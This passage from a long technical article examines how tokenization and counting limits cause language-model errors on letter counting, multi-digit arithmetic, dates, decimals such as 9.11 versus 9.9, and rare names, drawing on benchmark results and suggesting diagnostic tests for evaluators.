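The "strawberry" type of question was the easiest of the four. Finding a letter's last position was the hardest for every model.

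Uzan and Pinter then checked which word properties correlated with errors. The next table gives the average correlation between each property and a correct answer. A negative value means accuracy falls as the property increases, and a value near zero means there is little or no linear relationship.

| Property | Count a letter | Count different letters | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
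| Word length | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Size of the correct answer | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.31 | +0.07 |
| Number of tokens in the word | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Average letters per token | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Length of the token holding the letter | – | – | −0.23 | −0.15 |

On the counting tasks, word length and the true count predict errors better than the number of tokens does. On the position tasks, the length of the token that holds the letter also matters. For GPT-4o, the best model, that length was the strongest predictor, at −0.25 for the first position and −0.26 for the last.

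The pattern for positions is less consistent in weaker models. With Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, token length had almost no relationship with accuracy on the last position. These models rarely found the right position, and their guessing habits may have hidden any effect of token length. In this task, models generally named positions too late in the word, and three of them, including GPT-3.5-turbo, did much better when the letter was near the end.

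The low correlations for the number of tokens are weaker evidence against tokenization than they look. Long words usually have more tokens, so if length makes a question harder but a finer split makes it easier, the two effects could cancel out in a simple correlation.

Guessing could also explain part of the link between errors and the true count. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to most letter-counting questions and scored close to the 33% expected by chance. A model that always answers "1" is right only when the letter occurs once, so its accuracy falls as the true count rises even though it isn't counting. The models in CharBench tended to undercount, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

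### Hidden letters or poor counting

Researchers disagree about how much tokenization contributes to these errors. *StringLLM* (2024) argues that tokens carry too little information about their characters for a model to work with strings properly. Uzan and Pinter list *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), which tested models on four kinds of letter question, among the studies that found tokenization insignificant. Much of the disagreement comes from treating all letter tasks alike.

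Position tasks best support the view that tokenization hides letters. A model can encode that a token contains an n without encoding where the n is. To give the position, it needs the order of the letters in that token and the length of every token before it. Hiraoka and Inui's finding that models spell the later letters of a token less accurately also supports this view, as does the difficulty of reversing rare tokens. According to the LessWrong essay, ChatGPT could not reverse "riedenheit", a trivial task for a model that reads single characters.

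Letter-counting errors give more support to the view that models fail at the counting itself. When Zheng and colleagues gave every letter its own token, only about a fifth of Llama-3.1-8B's counting errors disappeared. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested counting without words. They asked 205 models to count the identical items in a string, such as a's separated by commas. Counting became unreliable at 50 items or fewer in half of the measurements, and it never stayed reliable beyond 627.

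Fifty is far more than any ordinary word requires, so this limit alone can't explain a miscount in "strawberry". But counting r's also means picking them out from other letters, which Dai and Fan found is much harder. When they mixed the target item with others, six open models that answered immediately counted correctly only 10% to 48% of the time, even for totals well within their usual range. This task resembles counting letters in a word, except that the items aren't packed into larger tokens.

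Counting all the letters in a word falls between these cases. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight open models. Without reasoning (working through the problem in writing before answering), accuracy was 97.7% for English words that were a single token and 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Larni and colleagues attribute the decline to tokenization, but the easiest words were those whose letters were all packed into one token, which is hard to reconcile with hidden letters being the main problem. The models may have learned the lengths of common words. With a rarer word, they have to add up the lengths of its pieces, and the word is usually longer too. For example, Gemma4-31B, whose tokenizer splits "undeclared" into unde + cl + ared, counted 11 letters instead of 10.

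Larni and colleagues also report that random strings were easier than English words with the same number of tokens. Length could explain this. English words averaged 3.2 letters per token and random strings 1.9, so a three-token English word would typically have nine or ten letters and a three-token random string about six.

A better comparison in the same study was between English words and random strings of the same length. Across all tasks, the difference was statistically significant in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Shorter tokens therefore seem to help, but most comparisons showed no clear difference.

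Several commenters on the LessWrong essay defend an intermediate explanation, that the model may be able to produce the letters and count them but not combine the two steps unless told to. Whether this counts as a tokenization error depends partly on the definition. A model that received each letter as a separate token would not need to recover the spelling first, so by the test in the previous section the tokenizer would still be a cause. But better prompting could fix the error without changing the tokenizer.

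### Where models stand in late 2026

The original "strawberry" question is no longer a useful test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading models of November 2025 answered it correctly but still failed on slight variations. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 made such mistakes, and Gemini answered incorrectly when the prompt added an extra r to the word and a distracting remark in brackets. The paper also presents signs from January 2026 that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. Its examples are hand-picked failures, so they don't show how often the models went wrong.

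Larni and colleagues published the most recent systematic scores in October 2026. After four solved examples, most configurations among the open models with at least 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-OSS-20B, scored 90% or more on judging word length, checking whether a word contains a letter, recognising palindromes and picking the longest string. Scores rose with model size. On word length, the Qwen3.5 models scored 69.8% with 2 billion parameters, 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion.

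The models almost always failed, however, to locate text by character position. Given a document of 200 to 500 words, they had to copy out the characters between two numbered positions. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded 6.75% of the time, and every other model scored 0.5% or less. The task is an extreme version of CharBench's position tasks, since the model has to keep track of hundreds or thousands of characters.

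Reasoning helped on some tasks and hurt on others:

| Task | Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one-token English words | open models | 97.7% | 100% |
| Length of English words with six or more tokens | open models | 46.2% | 75% |
| Recognising palindromes, no examples | Qwen3.6-27B | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| Recognising palindromes, four examples | Qwen3.6-27B | 95.2% | 88.6% |

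The benefit of reasoning is less certain than the first two rows suggest, because some models ran only with reasoning and others only without it. In the last row, the model missed more real palindromes when it reasoned, but its accuracy on other strings barely changed.

Evidence on the strongest closed models is thinner. Dai and Fan found that Claude Fable 5 counted identical items reliably up to 317, more than six times the median. In the 77 models they tested with and without reasoning, the median change from reasoning was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens at the median.

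That result probably doesn't apply to words. In a row of identical items, a note such as "twenty so far" can't be tied to a particular place. The letters of a word differ, so a model can write them out and number them. A leading model that does this should rarely fail on an ordinary word, but neither study includes a letter-counting score for such a model. The miscount of "seventeen" that Landymore reported in September 2026 came from ChatGPT's voice mode, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's strongest text models.

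### Diagnosing one word

When a model answers that "strawberry" contains two r's, the first thing to check is how the word was split into tokens. When GPT-4o tokenizes the question, the whole word is token 101830, so none of its letters is visible to the model. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives a typical split in other contexts as st + raw + berry, which puts one r in the second token and two in the third. An answer of two would match the r's in "berry" alone, but it could also be a guess, so the segmentation can't establish the cause of the error.

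Next, ask the model in a new conversation to spell the word with spaces between the letters, without mentioning a count. A missing or misplaced letter would point to a gap in what the model learned about that token. If the spelling is right, ask how many r's are in the spelled-out version.

*State Stream Transformer (SST)* describes a model that failed at this point. Told to work step by step, it correctly wrote S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, noted one R, and then gave the total as two. The paper attributes the error to tokenization and poor reasoning habits. But the letters were already spelled out, as in the "seventeen" clip, so the error more likely came from counting.

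More explicit instructions can help. One commenter on the LessWrong essay told GPT-3.5-turbo, by then an old model, to write one letter per line and keep a running count of the r's. The model got the correct total of three but labeled the A as the first r. An evaluator should read the working as well as the total, because the total can be correct even when the working contains a mistake that would matter in another word.

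The results suggest different causes:

| Spelling | Count from the spelled letters | Likely cause of the original error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Either | The model doesn't reliably know the letters in that token |
| Right | Wrong | The model counts badly |
| Right | Right | The model can recover the letters but didn't use them in its direct answer |

The last result is the hardest to interpret because spelling the word out both gives each letter its own token and gives the model more steps to work out the answer. The retokenization test from the previous section separates these effects, since it makes the letters visible without adding steps. If the model still miscounts the retokenized word but succeeds after spelling it out, the extra steps may have made the difference.

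## Diagnosing errors in arithmetic, dates and other numbers

A model receives a token such as "830" as a single unit without separate digits, just as it receives "berry" without separate letters. Numbers are also difficult because the value of a digit depends on how many digits follow it. To add two long numbers, a model has to match units with units and thousands with thousands, but the tokenizer may split the two numbers at different places.

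### How tokenizers group digits

Tokenizers split long numbers in four main ways.

| Method | 8302080 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular chunks | whatever chunks the vocabulary contains | GPT-3, Claude 2.1 |
| Single digits | 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma |
| Threes from the left | 830, 208, 0 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3, probably recent Claude models |
| Threes from the right | 8, 302, 080 | Arcee Trinity Large |

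BPE splits numbers into irregular chunks when developers let it treat digits like letters. Singh and Strouse (2024) found in *Tokenization counts* that GPT-3's tokenizer had a token for 710 but none for 711, and that it split four-digit numbers in several different ways. Many developers have since adopted fixed rules for splitting numbers. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen among the model families that give each digit its own token. OpenAI's open-weight models and the newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

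When a tokenizer groups digits from the left, a token's value depends on the length of the number. The token 830 stands for 8.3 million in 8302080 but 83 million in 83020800. *IGC* (2025), which connects a calculator to Llama 3.1, points out that this makes it harder to work out which token holds the units, the tens and so on.

Outsiders can count Claude's tokens but not see them. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) measured the token counts for numbers of 1 to 40 digits on two Claude models in September 2026. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits and every third digit after that. These counts are consistent with grouping digits in threes from either the left or the right.

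Grouping from the right is rarer. The developers of Arcee Trinity Large chose it because of Singh and Strouse's results, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Their first version took minutes to process some documents with very long strings of digits, so they limited each run to 510 digits before grouping it.

*TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, scores how closely a tokenizer's cuts in a number match those made by grouping the digits in threes from the right. In a seven-digit number, grouping from the right cuts after the first and fourth digits, and grouping from the left cuts after the third and sixth. No cuts match, so grouping from the left scores 0. In a nine-digit number, both cut after the third and sixth digits, so the score is 1. The direction of grouping makes no difference when the number of digits is divisible by three.

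### One sum in two groupings

The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 is simple when the groups start from the right.

| | Millions | Thousands | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 8 | 302 | 080 |
| Second number | 3 | 529 | 456 |
| Sum | 11 | 831 | 536 |

Each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it when digits are grouped into tokens from the right, but not when they are grouped from the left.

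| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 | 208 | 0 |
| Second number | 352 | 945 | 6 |
| Sum | 118 | 315 | 36 |

Adding the first tokens gives 1182, and a carry from the second tokens makes it 1183. Only 118 fits into the first token of the answer, so the 3 moves to the start of the second token and the later digits shift too.

### What commas did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

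Singh and Strouse tested whether the way digits are grouped into tokens affects accuracy. They gave 90 random sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with eight solved examples before each sum. OpenAI's service accepted only text, so they wrote the numbers with commas to force grouping from the right. With commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

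The researchers tested on GPT-3.5 whether commas help for reasons other than how they group digits. Familiarity with comma-separated numbers does not seem to explain the improvement, because spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well. Nor do the extra tokens, which give the model more steps of computation, seem to explain it. Adding spaces around the plus and equals signs did not bring the same improvement, and neither did placing separators by counting from the left, as in 830,208,0. Zheng and colleagues' later retokenization of Llama-3.1-8B, which left the text unchanged, also suggests that the grouping matters.

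To find out which sums went wrong, Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 another 1,300 sums with controlled digit lengths. It got 98% right when the numbers were written with commas. Without commas, it got about 94% right when the answer had as many digits as one of the addends, but only 8.25% (33 of 400) when the answer had more digits than either.

In every error on these longer answers, apart from two unusable replies, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit is the one that no longer fits in the first token in the example above. The number of carries in a sum made no clear difference to accuracy, and token frequency explained little. When GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong token, that token was more common than the right one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

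A difference in length between the addends caused few errors by itself. When GPT-3.5 added a 7-digit number to an 8-digit number, the tokens of the two numbers didn't line up, but it usually got the sum right if the answer's tokens lined up with those of either number.

### How confident GPT-3.5 was in the wrong digit

OpenAI's service also returned the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens at each step. From these, Singh and Strouse estimated a lower bound on the entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

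*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is 0 when one token has all the probability and ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when the probability is split evenly among ten tokens.

| Case | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Answer longer than both addends, wrong | 2.07 |
| Answer longer than both addends, right | 2.06 |
| Digit off by one in other sums | about 0.45 |
| Other sums, right | about 0.03 |

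On the longer answers, GPT-3.5 was close to guessing the fourth digit, even when it got that digit right. In about half of the errors, the correct token was among the five most likely, as we would expect from a guess among ten. A user would have seen a confident error, because the written answer looked as definite as any other, but the model was uncertain as measured by its token probabilities. Averaging confidence over the whole answer could hide this uncertainty, because it was concentrated in one digit.

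In the off-by-one errors, by contrast, GPT-3.5 was uncertain between two tokens, and the correct one always ranked second. Nearly all of these errors were in the last digit of a token. A carry from the next token can change that digit, but the model has to write it before the next token.

GPT-3.5 could regroup the digits if the examples showed it how. When it rewrote the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the researchers supplied the commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. Grouping had only a small effect on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but the effect was larger again for GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suspect that GPT-4 Turbo was a smaller model and less able to compensate.

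### Whether the question or the answer matters more

A tokenizer also determines how much of an answer the model has to produce at once. If 578 is one token, the model has to work out all three digits in a single step, whereas with single-digit tokens it can work them out one at a time. To separate this effect from the effect of how the question is tokenized, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers and varied the tokens of the question and the answer independently. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints in each condition.

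| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| single digits | single digits | 100% |
| one token each | single digits | 98.6% |
| single digits | one token | 98.9% |
| one token each | one token | 85.3% |

The researchers conclude that the tokens of the answer matter most, because models with the same kind of answer tokens had similar training curves. The accuracies in the table support this less clearly, since single digits on either side were enough to reach about 99%. Singh and Strouse's results also suggest that both sides matter, at least in a finished model, because commas in the answer alone did not restore GPT-3.5's accuracy.

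*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) also compared models trained from scratch, and single-digit tokens again did better than tokens of up to three digits, although they made the input longer. So grouping digits from the right may be better than grouping them from the left but still not be the best choice for arithmetic.

Models can, however, recover the digits inside a token, much as they recover letters. Llama 3 8B reads every number below 1,000 as one token. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that about 80% of the model's errors in sums of four to eight numbers affected a single digit, often not the last. If the model treated these tokens only as quantities, its wrong answers should be close to the right ones. It was also no better at comparing numbers that were far apart than numbers that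 were close, picking the larger one 94% of the time when the two differed only in the units and 92% when they differed only in the hundreds.

Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 on numerical reasoning. Only 11 stated how the models split numbers into tokens, and 83 compared models that split them differently without mentioning the difference. A higher arithmetic score in one of those 83 papers may partly reflect the tokenizer.

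### Sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on much longer sums. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers and asked for only the sum. Accuracy fell substantially with length for every model that worked without code, and most of these models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

One of the two patterns the researchers looked for in the wrong answers was misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For example, a model asked for 8302080 + 3529456 might instead add 83020800 + 3529456 and give an answer beginning 865502. A wrong answer counts as a misalignment only if its first six digits match a shifted sum, which would happen in about 0.002% of random answers.

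A close carry error occurs in the digit to the left of a column that adds up to 9 or 10. In 352 + 243 = 595, the tens add up to 9, so there is nothing to carry. A model that carries anyway writes 695. In 352 + 253 = 605, the tens add up to 10, and a model that omits the carry writes 505.

These patterns account for more than half of every model's errors.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors that fit either pattern | Most common shift |
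|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to three | 87.9% | three places |
| GPT-4o | up to three | 77.5% | three places |
| GPT-5 | up to three | 62.9% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | one | 92.4% | one place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | one | 60.4% | one place |
| Gemma 3 27B | one | 55.6% | one place |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct one and sometimes thousands of digits long.

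The last column suggests that tokens influence how models misalign numbers. Two of the models with three-digit tokens tended to shift a number by three places, and the models with single-digit tokens tended to shift it by one, which in each case is the length of a full token.

GPT-5's results are stronger evidence because they come from comparisons within one model. Its accuracy was higher when the number of digits was divisible by three, which is when every token holds exactly three digits. Other lengths leave a token of one or two digits at the end. GPT-4o's and Claude Opus 4.1's misalignment errors also followed a three-digit cycle, while those of the models with single-digit tokens did not.

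A weakness for answers longer than the addends is probably not the fault that affected GPT-3.5. About 60% of random sums of two equally long numbers have one more digit than the addends, and that share is nearly the same at every length. Such a weakness would therefore lower accuracy at all lengths and would not by itself make accuracy rise and fall in a three-digit cycle.

There is also evidence against blaming the tokenizer for misalignment in general. The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, even though their tokens always hold the same number of digits. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, and that leftover tokens of one or two digits undo part of the benefit. This would fit the fact that three-digit tokens leave a model with fewer tokens to keep track of in a long number. But the models differ in many other ways, so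 the comparison can't show whether token length caused the difference.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, but it still made mistakes. Sometimes it didn't use the code tool, and sometimes it miscopied the tool's correct result. A wrong sum from a model with a calculator may therefore be a copying error.

### Carries that fail at random

Close carry errors look much less like a tokenization problem. Bie and colleagues found that a very simple model often describes them well. Suppose a language model fails at each close carry with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets a sum with *n* close carries right with probability

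P(correct) = (1 − *p*)^*n*.

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If the chance of an error at each close carry is *p* = 0.02, the chance of a correct answer is 0.98^15, or about 74%. A 25-digit sum has about five close carries and a 90% chance of a correct answer. Accuracy can thus fall steadily with length even though the model is 98% reliable at every difficult step, and the calculation does not depend on tokens.

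The researchers fitted *p* separately for each model and checked how many close carries the model got right before its first failure. The prediction was closest for Gemma 3 27B, which tokenizes numbers one digit at a time. Several other models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than the formula predicted.

The order of writing explains these errors better than hidden digits do. Carries move from right to left, but models write from left to right, so they must predict a carry before writing the digits that produce it. Baeumel and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by writing every number backwards. When they repeated the experiment in the normal order, models that wrote answers one digit at a time had partly worked out later digits before writing the first. A classifier could read the second digit from the model's internal state with 29% or 69% accuracy,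 depending on how the model read the question, compared with 11% or 12% for reversed numbers.

Tokens may still influence where a carry fails, as the off-by-one errors at the ends of GPT-3.5's tokens suggest.

### Reading a wrong sum

Because these errors leave different traces, an evaluator can learn a good deal by comparing the wrong answer with the right one.

| Wrong answer | Likely problem | Next check |
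|---|---|---|
| First three digits right, fourth wrong, and the answer is longer than both addends | Grouping from the left | Write both numbers with commas |
| First six or more digits match a shifted sum | Misalignment, perhaps related to tokens if the shift is three places | Test similar sums one and two digits longer |
| First wrong digit is off by one, next to a column that adds up to 9 or 10 | A failed carry | Ask for the sum column by column |

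For 8302080 + 3529456, the answer 11871536 would fit the first row and 86550256 the second. The third row can't apply, because none of the columns adds up to 9 or 10. One answer is weak evidence, so the evaluator should try at least 20 sums of the same form. If accuracy improves with commas but not with separators in the wrong places, the tokenizer's digit grouping is probably causing the errors.

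### Newer models and longer reasoning

In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on the Number Cookbook, a benchmark of basic tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. The table compares the models' results on numbers of the benchmark's usual lengths and on longer numbers.

| Model | Usual lengths | Longer numbers |
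|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4% | 85.0% |

With more thinking, Gemini 3 did much better on longer numbers but somewhat worse on numbers of the usual length, and it used about 21 times as many tokens. On longer numbers, thinking raised accuracy by 29 points on calculation and digit manipulation but by only 9 points on tasks such as comparing and converting numbers. Ni concludes that reasoning helps a model carry out a procedure but can't fix how it reads a number.

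An improvement after written reasoning doesn't show whether tokenization caused the original error. A model that reasons in writing can copy a number out digit by digit, which gives it new tokens to work from. GPT-3.5 did something similar when it repeated a sum with commas.

Some of Ni's scores also look doubtful. Gemini 3 with minimal thinking solved only 26.4% of a set of grade-school word problems, which is so low for a model of its kind that the answer format or the grading may have been at fault.

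### Dates

A date without separators can lose its structure when a tokenizer splits it. In American order, 10271606 means 27 October 1606. Llama 3's tokenizer cuts it into 102, 716 and 06, so no token corresponds to the month, the day or the year. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, measured such damage with a fragmentation ratio:

*F* = 0.10 × *s* + 0.10 × *d* + 0.05 × (extra tokens) + 0.30 × *θ*.

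Here *s* is 1 if a cut damages the year, month or day, and *d* is 1 if a separator disappears. *θ* ranges from 0 if the tokens are exactly 10, 27 and 1606 to 1 if none of them match. Llama 3's tokenization has a damaged month, no lost separators, no extra tokens and no matches, so its ratio is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

The researchers tested models on 6,500 questions that asked them to find facts for a date, recognise the same date in two formats, or add and subtract days. On the fact-finding questions, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.61 across six models and four periods. The correlation across six date formats was −0.42. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.5% for dates from 2010 to 2025, 61.7% for dates before 2000 and 58.2% for dates after 2025.

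Rarity could explain much of this pattern. Training data contains more about recent years, and a question about which team someone played for on a certain day also requires knowledge of that person's career. Comparisons between models don't support the tokenization explanation either. Qwen2.5-7B, which splits numbers into single digits, has an average ratio of 0.55, almost twice Llama-3.1-8B's 0.29, but it averaged 57.1% over the three tasks, compared with Llama's 50.3%.

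Separators made a clearer difference. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.2% with dates in the form DD/MM/YYYY and 61.2% without the slashes. The slashes add tokens, so a higher token count does not explain the lower score. They separate the day, month and year for the tokenizer, but they also show where each part begins, which would help a human reader too.

Larger models seem to reassemble dates within a smaller fraction of their layers. Bhatia and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from a Qwen2.5 model's internal state whether two dates in different formats were the same. For dates between 1600 and 2010, a classifier reached 80% accuracy halfway through the layers of the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, but only a seventh of the way through the 7-billion-parameter model. But for dates from 2010 to 2025, the larger model needed about 60% of its layers. The researchers attribute this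 to uneven splitting of the "20" at the start of the year, but that can't be the cause in Qwen, because its tokenizer always splits "20" into 2 and 0.

A follow-up suggests that the effect of fragmentation depends on the language. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on 15,000 questions in five languages. On date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. In an analysis of 285,000 answers that allowed for differences between models and between questions, more fragmentation still predicted more errors in Arabic and Hausa but made almost no difference in English, German and Chinese.

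The researchers suggest that models see enough split dates in widely used languages to learn how to put them together. Most models did worse in Hausa than in English, and the shortage of Hausa text is a more likely reason than fragmentation. The web corpus that the researchers used as a guide contains 0.3 gigabytes of Hausa and 300 gigabytes of English. Every tokenizer they measured fragmented ordinary Hausa dates less than English ones. Gemma 3's tokenizer had one of the highest fragmentation ratios for Hausa, yet the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters had the second-best average score in that language.

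To tell whether a model misreads a date or lacks knowledge of the period, an evaluator can write the same date as 10271606, 10/27/1606 and 27 October 1606. If the model fails only on the compact form, the problem lies in reading the date. The evaluator can then split the same string into different tokens to test whether the original tokens or the missing separators are responsible.

### Decimals such as 9.11 and 9.9

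Some models rate 9.11 as larger than 9.9. The usual explanation is that the tokenizer splits the numbers into `9` `.` `11` and `9` `.` `9`, so the model compares 11 with 9. Ni presents this error as a typical tokenization artifact but doesn't test the explanation by changing the tokens.

A model that reads single digits can make the same mistake. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B compared 9.11 with 9.8 and reasoned that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Its tokenizer had not joined the two ones, so the model itself treated the digits after the point as a whole number. This treatment is correct for software versions and numbered chapters, where 9.11 comes after 9.8.

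Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the wording around the numbers could reverse the answer. When comparing 9.8 and 9.11, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was always wrong if the prompt was in question-and-answer form and always right if a simpler prompt ended in "Answer:". Each result comes from 1,000 runs at a temperature of 0, where a model gives nearly the same output every time, so the runs for each prompt are closer to one observation than to 1,000.

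In Sandoval's tests of other pairs, the model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12 in both formats, although Llama's tokenizer splits that pair the same way as 9.8 and 9.11. It also correctly compared 7.85 with 7.9 and 3.4 with 3.25. Of the five pairs, only 9.8/9.11 and 10.9/10.11 produced the error, so a two-digit token after the decimal point is not enough to cause it.

Sandoval could correct the model's answer for 9.8 and 9.11 by copying the output of one attention layer from the successful prompt into the failing one. Attention layers combine information from different tokens. The two numbers had the same tokens in both prompts, so the model could compare them correctly from those tokens. The same repair failed for 10.9 and 10.11.

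Among newer models, Ni found that Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably compare much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 could, and attributes the difference to the models' tokenizers. But Claude and GPT models appear to group digits in similar ways, so a difference between those two is weak evidence for that explanation.

To test whether tokenization causes a model to say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, an evaluator can keep the text as it is and give each digit its own token. If the model still chooses 9.11, it is probably applying the wrong rule. Rewriting 9.9 as 9.90 is a weaker test. Both numbers then have two digits after the point, so even a model that wrongly compares those digits as whole numbers will answer correctly, and its success doesn't implicate the tokenizer.

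### Long identifiers

Models usually need to copy account numbers and tracking codes rather than calculate with them. Grouping digits in threes from the left can give two similar identifiers very different tokens. For example, 40718823561 becomes 407, 188, 235 and 61. Without the zero, it becomes 471, 882, 356 and 1, which shares no tokens with the original. With single-digit tokens, the two versions would differ by one token.

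Little research has tested whether this leads models to confuse identifiers. The closest evidence comes from *StringLLM*, which tested models on strings including hashes, the sequences of letters and digits that programs compute as fingerprints of data. Models processed hashes more accurately than ordinary text in various languages, which the paper attributes to hashes splitting into shorter tokens. But short tokens evidently don't guarantee accuracy, because models did poorly on random strings full of punctuation, which also split into short tokens.

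In Singh and Strouse's experiments, GPT-3.5 recovered most of its lost accuracy by rewriting seven- to nine-digit numbers with commas, which changed their tokens. But when the researchers put the commas in unusual places, as in 830,208,0, the model sometimes miscopied the number by adding zeros at the end, as if to complete the last group. The extra zeros make a sum wrong and could turn an account number into another customer's.

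Errors with identifiers are easier to diagnose than most because the prompt contains the correct string. The evaluator can ask the model to repeat only the identifier, then compare the two strings character by character. If they match but the model still describes the wrong account, the mistake came later, in the search or in the model's use of the result.

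## Diagnosing errors on rare names and unusual strings

An evaluator can check a copied account number against the prompt, but a fact about a person, a drug or a company is harder to check because the model has to recognise the name and then recall something the prompt doesn't contain. When a user asks where a little-known singer was born, the tokenizer splits the name into pieces, the model's early layers combine the pieces into a representation of one person, and later layers retrieve a birthplace. If the early layers combine the pieces badly, the model may retrieve the birthplace of a more famous singer with a similar name. But the model may also not have learned the singer's birthplace, and the wrong answer could look the same in either case.

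### How a model rebuilds a split name

Researchers use the term detokenization for the step in which a model combines the tokens of a word or name. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". Later work found that early layers also combine the tokens of names such as "Beats Music".

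In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) measured how often Llama 2 7B combines the tokens of a split word into a representation of the whole word. They ran the model on Wikipedia text and took its internal state at the last token of each split word. They then put that state into a new prompt in place of a word and asked the model to repeat the word twice. If the state represents the whole word, the model should be able to write out all of its tokens. States from the best layer produced the right word 64% of the time, but 22.6% of the split words never came out right from any layer. The researchers suggest that the model has no stored entry for those words. The model may still be able to use some of them, since the test reads the state at only one position.

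The model also matched about 40% of misspelled words to the intended word, compared with more than 80% of correctly spelled words that the researchers had split artificially. Such matching is useful for typos but could be harmful for names, because a rare name that differs by one letter from a common one looks like a typo of it.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how models combine the pieces of a word. They split words that are normally single tokens in two and measured how closely the model's state at the second piece resembled its state for the intact word, with 1 being a perfect match. Splitting "poor" into po + or gave 0.91, but splitting "error" into err + or gave only 0.48. The model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time for the best-rebuilt fifth of words, but only 24% of the time for the worst-rebuilt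 fifth. After advance + d, for example, the model predicted "raft", as if the d had started the word "draft".

The researchers also pushed the model from one word towards another by copying the output of a single early attention layer. They took it from a well-rebuilt word, such as "poor", and put it into the run for a badly rebuilt word with the same ending, such as "error". Across 6,409 pairs, this moved the model's state about halfway to the well-rebuilt word. Rebuilding even a six-token word took only about a fifth of the layers. A simple classifier could predict from the model's state at that depth whether the rebuilding would succeed. Given one success and one failure, it ranked them correctly 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% for words in sentences.

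This is good evidence that models rebuild words and sometimes fail. But the method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, and rare names have none, so Busigin and Pinter note that they can't say whether the same mechanism handles proper names.

If a model rebuilds a name from its tokens, an error in that step would affect the facts it retrieves. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) suggests that when a name has several tokens, knowledge about what it names accumulates at the last one. When the name is a single token, the word after it plays a larger part. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that the state at the last token of a multi-token name quickly loses information about the earlier tokens in the model's early layers. A model that has misread a name may therefore have little chance to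 correct the error, although its later layers can still attend to the earlier tokens.

### Why rarity and fragmentation are hard to separate

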